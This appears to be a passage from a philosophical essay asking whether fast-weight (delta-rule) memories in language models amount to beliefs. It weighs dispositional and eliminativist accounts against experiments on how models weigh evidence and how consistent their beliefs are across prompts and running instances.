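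Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act in language models. They argue that a model's activations meet five conditions philosophers have set for representation. Fast weights plausibly meet at least three of them: they carry information about the text, they can change what the model writes, and training shaped them because they improved its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on action inconclusive because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

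Storing a content also doesn't settle what attitude the model takes to it. A model might read "the train arrives at 7:15" in a message, in a novel, or after the word "suppose". The delta rule has no separate operation for facts, so the layer could link the same time to the same key in all three cases. The keys and values in later layers may also carry information about the source, but only later behaviour would show whether the model takes the time to be true or merely keeps track of the story.

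### Matching the profile of a believer

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is to match a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions people associate with that belief. In his example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is apt to say so, go to the fridge for a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that the person has the belief.

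Someone who believes the train arrives at a certain time would do more than answer "When does it arrive?" They would also say that it gets in after seven, suggest leaving at 6:50 for a 25-minute drive, and object if somebody planned to be at the station for 6:40.

A single association supports surprisingly few of these. Suppose the matrix holds only the arrival time, *v*, at the key for the train, *k*. Querying it with *k* returns *v*. Querying it with *v*, as a model might when asked what arrives at 7:15, gives

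$$S v = v\,(k \cdot v)$$

This is still a multiple of the time, so the matrix can't return the train. The model needs a second association, or some other way, to answer the reverse question. It also needs slow weights that can compare times and subtract 25 minutes. Any belief would therefore belong to the whole model, and the matrix could at most sustain the relevant dispositions. Researchers could test whether it does by swapping the fast weights between two runs and checking how many of the answers, inferences and plans change with them.

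Failing to show a disposition doesn't always count against a belief. Schwitzgebel imagines a man who is too stingy to admit that he has beer, and a model might similarly withhold someone's travel plans for privacy. But if a model answers "7:15" when asked and then writes 6:40 in an itinerary, no such reason explains the mismatch, so it does count against the belief.

*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses a human version of this failure. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He immediately realises that he has to take another route, but on each of the next two days he drives towards the bridge. Schwitzgebel calls the realisation a judgement, which is an event, and reserves "belief" for the broader pattern of dispositions. Ben has made the judgement, but it is not quite right to say either that he believes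 the bridge is closed or that he doesn't.

A model that gives the right time in one format and the wrong one in another would also be in between believing and not believing. Similarly, in Saka's experiments, a model trained on a sentence could recite a rule perfectly but not apply it. Schwitzgebel also suggests that knowledge may be more like a capacity and belief more like a tendency. On that view, Ben knows about the bridge without fully believing it, and a model that can produce the arrival time under the right prompt might know it without believing it.

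### Beliefs that last a minute

How long would the dispositions have to last? Schwitzgebel imagines meeting a man at a party, saying "Nice to meet you, Jerry!", and forgetting the name within a minute. He asks whether he believes, as he says it, that the man's name is Jerry. One test is whether he would give the right name if somebody asked him in the hotel lobby. He would if we imagine him there with his mind as it is now, but not if we imagine that his mind has moved on to other things. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a definite answer, and lets it depend on why we are asking.

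An experimenter can test a fast-weight model both ways by asking one copy of the state about the train immediately and another after a 500-token soup recipe. If the memory decays quickly, the second copy may retain almost nothing of the arrival time, so the first might show the whole profile of the belief and the second none of it. A user can then reasonably say that the model believes the train arrives at 7:15 if they want to know whether it has understood the message, but not if they plan to rely on it an hour later.

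Schwitzgebel's account also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that an AI system without experiences could then be at most a borderline believer, however closely its behavior matched a believer's. They see little reason to require experience, since most theories of belief don't.

Others, including Moore and Botterill (2023) in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the dispositional approach entirely. A natural objection is that people cite beliefs to explain why dispositions occur together, and a cluster of dispositions can't explain itself. Anyone convinced by this will want to know whether the network contains anything that could be the belief.

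### The argument that networks have no beliefs to find

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some neural networks contain no beliefs. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs either, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston. According to *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, this is the most widely debated argument from neural networks to eliminativism, the thesis that beliefs don't exist.

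Ramsey and colleagues start from everyday psychology, which they think treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. They call this "propositional modularity", and give two main reasons for it:

- People can gain or lose a single belief. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
- One belief can be at work while another does nothing. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either fact would show that the butler is lying about having stayed at the hotel and come back by train. Clouseau may have used only one of them, and it makes sense to ask which.

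They then trained a small network to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 adjustable numbers in total. Each answer depended on many of these numbers, each of which helped to store many of the sentences. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", its differences from the first were spread throughout the weights. They could not identify any part of the second network as the belief that fish have eggs, and they thought it made no sense to ask whether that belief had played a role in a particular answer.

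Ramsey and colleagues argue that beliefs can't be patterns of activation, because a belief lasts for years and a person has many at once, while a network has one pattern of activation at a time. They also reject the idea that a belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. These dispositions last, but the same weights underlie all of them, so one can't be active while the others are inactive. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden way of separating the beliefs might exist, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument.

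The philosopher George Botterill published a reply in 1994. Other defenders of everyday psychology have argued that such networks could supplement it rather than compete with it. A dispositionalist can also deny that belief requires separate parts inside the head, but it is then harder to say how Clouseau's inferring from the hotel differs from his inferring from the train.

### How far delta-rule writes separate beliefs

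Fast weights are closer to what everyday psychology requires of a belief than the network that Ramsey and colleagues trained. Critics objected that a person can learn where the keys are from one sentence, whereas that network would need retraining. A delta-rule layer can store an association from one sentence. Unlike activation patterns, these associations persist between uses, and the layer's matrix can hold many of them at once.

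If the keys are orthogonal, the layer can also lose one association at a time. Writing zero at a key *k* of length 1, with β = 1, gives

$$S' = S - (S k)\,k^\top$$

The new matrix returns zero for *k* and the same values as before for every key orthogonal to *k*, as in the example of Henry's nap.

The question about Clouseau can also be answered, by calculating how much each stored fact contributes to the result. Suppose a memory holds 5 at the key (1, 0), standing for the fact about the hotel, and 10 at (0, 1), standing for the fact about the train. A query of (1, 0) uses only the hotel fact. A query of (0.8, 0.6) gets 4 from the hotel fact and 6 from the train fact.

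Real keys overlap, though, so separateness is a matter of degree. This isn't obviously a problem for belief, because learning one fact often disturbs a person's memory of similar ones.

A bigger problem is that an association isn't a proposition. The layer writes once per token in every head, so "the train will now arrive at 7:15" produces many writes across many layers. Some may record the topic or the grammar, and several may each hold part of the arrival time. To delete only the belief, an engineer would have to find every write that contributes to it and remove just that contribution. The *WriteSAE* results suggest that this may be harder in a layer without a decay gate.

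Ramsey and colleagues also argued that networks storing the same fact share no feature that a scientist could use to classify them. Two differently trained models may indeed represent "7:15" in unrelated ways. But all running copies of one model share their slow weights, and the memories of those that have stored the arrival time may return roughly the same value for roughly the same key. If so, a scientist could use that shared feature to make general claims about these copies, such as that they will tend to answer "7:15".

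The slow weights are still superposed in the way Ramsey and colleagues described, and they determine what the keys and values mean. So at best, delta-rule writes separate the things a model has recently read from one another, but leave its background knowledge as entangled as before.

### How much evidence is behind an answer

Beliefs differ in how much evidence supports them, and a basic delta-rule memory loses this information. A person who has checked an arrival time in ten places should be harder to persuade that it is wrong than one who overheard it once, even if both would say "7:15".

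Suppose a memory starts at zero with β = 0.5, and each observation is a 1 or a 0 at the same key. After *n* observations of 1, the memory returns 1 − 0.5ⁿ. An observation of 0 then halves that value. The table compares this memory with a running average.

| | After one 1 | Then a 0 | After ten 1s | Then a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.4995 |
| Running average | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.909 |

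After ten 1s, a new observation of 0 lowers the average only to 10/11, because it is one of eleven. The delta rule gives the new observation half the weight, however many came before. Ten observations of 1 bring the delta rule's answer closer to 1 than a single one does, but they don't make it more resistant to change.

A running average, by contrast, needs a count. It is a delta rule with β = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations so far. A model could in principle reproduce it by lowering β as observations accumulate, since β can depend on what the model has already read. An additive memory without decay could also keep a count by adding 1 at a "number of observations" key each time. A stack of delta-rule layers could do so if one layer looked up the old count and the next wrote a larger one. Recursive least squares already keeps a count of sorts in its second matrix. A fixed-size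 state can therefore hold the weight of evidence, but the basic matrix doesn't do so by itself.

### A test of weight in trained models

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured the weight of evidence in nine models with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. The models read about a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. Some prompts gave the full sequence of tosses, and others gave only a summary, such as "48 heads and 16 tails". In other conditions, the text stated a probability or the researchers altered the activations directly. The researchers then asked the models for an estimate, added new tosses (usually sixteen), and checked how far the estimate moved.

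They fitted the final estimate to the proportion of heads in the old evidence, π, and in the new tosses, κ:

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + b\,\kappa \qquad\qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{b}$$

Here *m* is the number of new tosses, and *w* is the number of new tosses that would carry as much weight as the old evidence. (Li and colleagues write *S* for *b*.) For an ideal observer, *w* is the number of old tosses, whether they were listed or summarised. For a delta-rule memory with a constant β, a single new toss leaves a share 1 − β of the old answer and contributes a share β, so *w* can't exceed (1 − β)/β. This limit is 1 for β = 0.5 and 9 for β = 0.1, however many old tosses there were.

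The trained models weren't ideal observers. Across all nine, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a sequence and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The table shows results for five of the larger models on two questions that should get the same answer: how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and how probable heads is on the next toss.

| Model | Hundred tosses: sequence | Hundred tosses: summary | Next toss: sequence | Next toss: summary |
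|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64. But when three models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and the 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer but not the evidence for it, and reread the text to work out the weight of that evidence again. The results fit this explanation well, but Li and colleagues say they are behavioural and don't identify the mechanism.

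None of the nine models had only a fixed-size state. Qwen3.8-27B and the two Qwen3.5 models are hybrids, so they can use attention to look back at the tosses. A pure DeltaNet can't look back, so whatever weight its answer has must come from its state. That would make it a much better test of whether fast weights can hold evidence as well as conclusions.

One result does hint at a difference. Li and colleagues added a vector to the activations at the end of a sequence, which shifted the model's prediction as if it had seen more heads or more tails. In two 8-billion-parameter transformers, at most 12% and 24% of the shift remained after sixteen new tosses, whereas just over 40% of a natural belief remained. In Qwen3.8-27B, 40% of the shift remained when they altered sixteen positions, compared with 29% of a natural belief. Perhaps the recurrent layers had stored the shift. Li and colleagues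 caution that Qwen3.8-27B is also a newer model, so they can't attribute the difference to its architecture.

Even in that model, adding the difference between the activations for 64 tosses and for 8 didn't give a short sequence the weight of a long one. After the addition, the short sequence counted for only as much as 2 or 3 new tosses, against 21 for the long one. The experiment didn't include transplanting the recurrent state itself, which might have worked better.

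### Whether one belief can explain many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for belief in a way that suits philosophers who care more about prediction than mechanism. If a model acts as though it believes something to some degree, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about that belief.

Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. They gave a model 16 separate prompts for each case. In some they asked for a probability, and in others they asked it to make a decision, accept a bet or weigh how bad errors would be. They inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

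For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often changed their decisions when a choice was framed as a bet. In the best models, one stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful description of capable models in these settings. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

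Li and colleagues found that the same evidence could have quite different effects depending on its form. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Smolin and Wilder's result, because Li and colleagues tested how a model's answers change, while Smolin and Wilder tested whether the answers agree at one time. A memory with β = 0.5 could give perfectly consistent answers to all 16 prompts and then lose half of its estimate after one contrary observation. To count as a belief, a state should do reasonably well on both tests.

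### The trained model or the running instance

Whether "the model" has a belief, or has learned something, depends on whether the term means the trained model or one running instance of it. One instance may have read that a train arrives at 7:15, and another that the same train has been cancelled. If these beliefs belonged to the trained model, it would hold both, even though they contradict each other.

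Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimates depend on the instance. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about each case five separate times, then sampled several estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers from one instance helped to predict another's, but other answers from the same instance usually predicted them better.

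The results support attributing some beliefs to the trained model and others to individual instances. If all instances are disposed to say something, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it can reasonably count as a belief of the trained model. What an instance has concluded or read for itself belongs to that instance. The experiment doesn't show where an instance keeps this information, since the reasoning stayed in the context, where the models could reread it.

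In a purely recurrent model, the instance would be the slow weights together with the current state. The state alone can't hold a belief, because fast weights saved to a disk can't produce answers on their own.

An instance is an unusual sort of believer because its state can be copied. If an operator copies a state that holds a train time of 7:15 and runs both copies, both instances will be disposed to give that time. If one then reads that the train has been cancelled, only that one should change its answer. It seems best to count them as two believers with a shared past, at least once they have read different things. Resetting the state leaves only the trained model's beliefs.

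An operator can also undo a change of mind by restoring an earlier copy of the state. The instance would then give 6:40 again because the correction was gone, not because it had found a reason to doubt it. This doesn't show that it lacked a belief beforehand, since a head injury could do the same to a person. But people expect beliefs to change mostly in response to evidence, and an instance that an operator regularly rewinds would meet that expectation poorly.

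### Belief, something like belief, or neither

The case for belief is strongest for a model that has no attention and relies on its fast weights for everything it has read. Suppose such a model gives the right arrival time, plans around it, corrects people who get it wrong, and revises its answer when the timetable changes. A dispositionalist who doesn't require experience would have no good reason to deny that the instance believes the train arrives at 7:15, and the fast weights would sustain that belief. Current models fall short. The pure DeltaNet that Hwang and colleagues tested usually failed to distinguish similar items, and no experiment described here has tested a model of this kind for the wider pattern of inferences and plans.

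"Something like belief" fits the present evidence better. Chalmers's generalized attitudes don't require a mind, and Schwitzgebel's account allows in-between cases. A fast-weight state can carry information from a text, influence later answers and be corrected, which is more than a diary can do. But it may support only a narrow range of behaviour, fade within a few hundred tokens, and not indicate how much evidence it rests on. A description of such a system could stop at these facts, because for Schwitzgebel, once the dispositions are known, there is no further question about what the system really believes.

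A representationalist thinks belief takes more than dispositions, and might reasonably say that the state holds nothing close to a belief. On this view, the association between "train" and "7:15" is only a link between two vectors. It becomes a belief only if the rest of the system treats it as true rather than fictional or supposed, and nobody has shown that a delta-rule state marks this difference. The objection is especially strong for hybrid models such as Qwen3.5-4B, where exact facts seem to come mostly from attention. If an instance of that model believes anything about the train, the belief probably depends more on the message's stored keys and values than on the fast weights.
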